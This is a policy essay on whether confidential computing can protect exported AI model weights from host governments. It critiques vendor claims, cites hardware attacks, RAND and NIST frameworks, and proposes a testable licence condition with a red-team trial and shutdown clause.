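Sales language has changed little. On a page updated in July 2026, Nvidia offers to "prevent data exposure at the exact moment of inference". In August, Federal News Network's commentary *The missing component of government AI deployment trust* (2026) claimed that even an administrator with every credential "can’t read the contents", and that the hardware blocks this kind of access for anyone, including the system's own operators. The claim about administrators is defensible while the software is up to date, but extending it to "anyone" has been untenable since October 2025, when the TEE.fail team extracted keys from a protected virtual machine.

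Official wording is milder but no more precise. In a 2026 draft, NIST, the US standards institute, describes confidential computing as an effective approach to protecting AI data from malware, theft and "other security-related vulnerabilities". This description doesn't specify who the attacker is or whether they have physical access to the machine.

Vendors have little commercial reason to be more exact. According to research by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the market analyst IDC, cited by VentureBeat, 75 percent of organizations were adopting confidential computing, though 57 percent were only running pilots. Most of these customers worry about hackers and rogue administrators, and the advertised protection against them is real.

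Security specialists talked about raising attackers' costs both before and after the attacks. In May 2025, months before the first interposer paper, Thiergart told her audience that "we can make it a lot more expensive for adversaries to attack us". The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, which was for a model's owner to keep the weights confidential "without needing to trust the other two parties", meaning the customer and the company that hosts the service. The main change since the attacks is that specialists now ask for new chips, new buildings or both. Their request for accelerators that do not depend on a CPU enclave suggests they do not think today's enclaves can keep out a state.

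### A condition that someone could fail

A licence condition can support a claim about a host state only if it names the attacker, the access that attacker has, the period it covers and the test that decides whether the condition holds. Here is one that is too strong:

> The exporter shall ensure that confidential computing prevents the host government from obtaining the model weights.

The requirement specifies only the attacker, so no company could honestly certify that it complies and no inspector could check. Washington would learn of a breach only after the theft, if at all. An exporter would probably comply by turning on confidential computing and filing the attestation reports, which someone with a stolen key could forge.

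RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a recent example of requirements that can be checked. It lists 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, which an inspector can go through. The controls address 31 kinds of attack, and RAND expects a company to put them in place within six to 12 months. RAND does not claim that SL3 protects against states, so meeting all 262 controls would not show that a company could resist one.

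NIST may eventually supply official guidance. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft that responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. The draft is voluntary, but earlier NIST publications have become binding through government contracts. It divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, and assigns most of it to operators. At Stargate UAE, responsibility would therefore fall more on the American companies running the machines than on the host government.

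For an enclave, a checkable condition could read:

> The developer will release the key that decrypts the model's weights only to server types that passed this test in the past 12 months. An independent laboratory takes three servers at random from a delivered shipment. Ten specialists have 90 days and $1 million to obtain the weights, that key or an attestation key. They control all software outside the enclave and may attach any device to the circuit boards, but may not open a chip's package. The server type fails if they succeed. If it fails, or if anyone publishes an attack within these limits, the developer stops releasing keys to that type within seven days and shuts down the model on every such server.

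The team and budget match RAND's OC3 class, and the access matches what a host could have in its own building without a chip laboratory. The last sentence includes a shutdown because withholding keys does not affect a server that already holds the weights. Intel servers that TEE.fail affects would fail the test immediately, since the researchers have published an attack within these limits. The result for the GB300 is unknown, which is a good reason to run the test. At $1 million, the test would cost about a thousandth of the $1 billion that press reports give as the value of 35,000 of those chips.

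Passing would show that ten capable people failed under those limits. A Gulf state could assign a hundred people for a year and open as many packages as it wanted, so regulators should state this limitation in the condition and not present a pass as proof against the state. The 90 days are the weakest term, because a host can practice on its own servers long before a valuable model arrives. Regulators could lengthen the period or pay the testers a bonus for success to keep them trying.

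Humain's export licences could presumably still include a condition like this. G42 no longer needs licences for the most advanced chips, so the condition would have to go into the contract between the developer and the companies that run the site.
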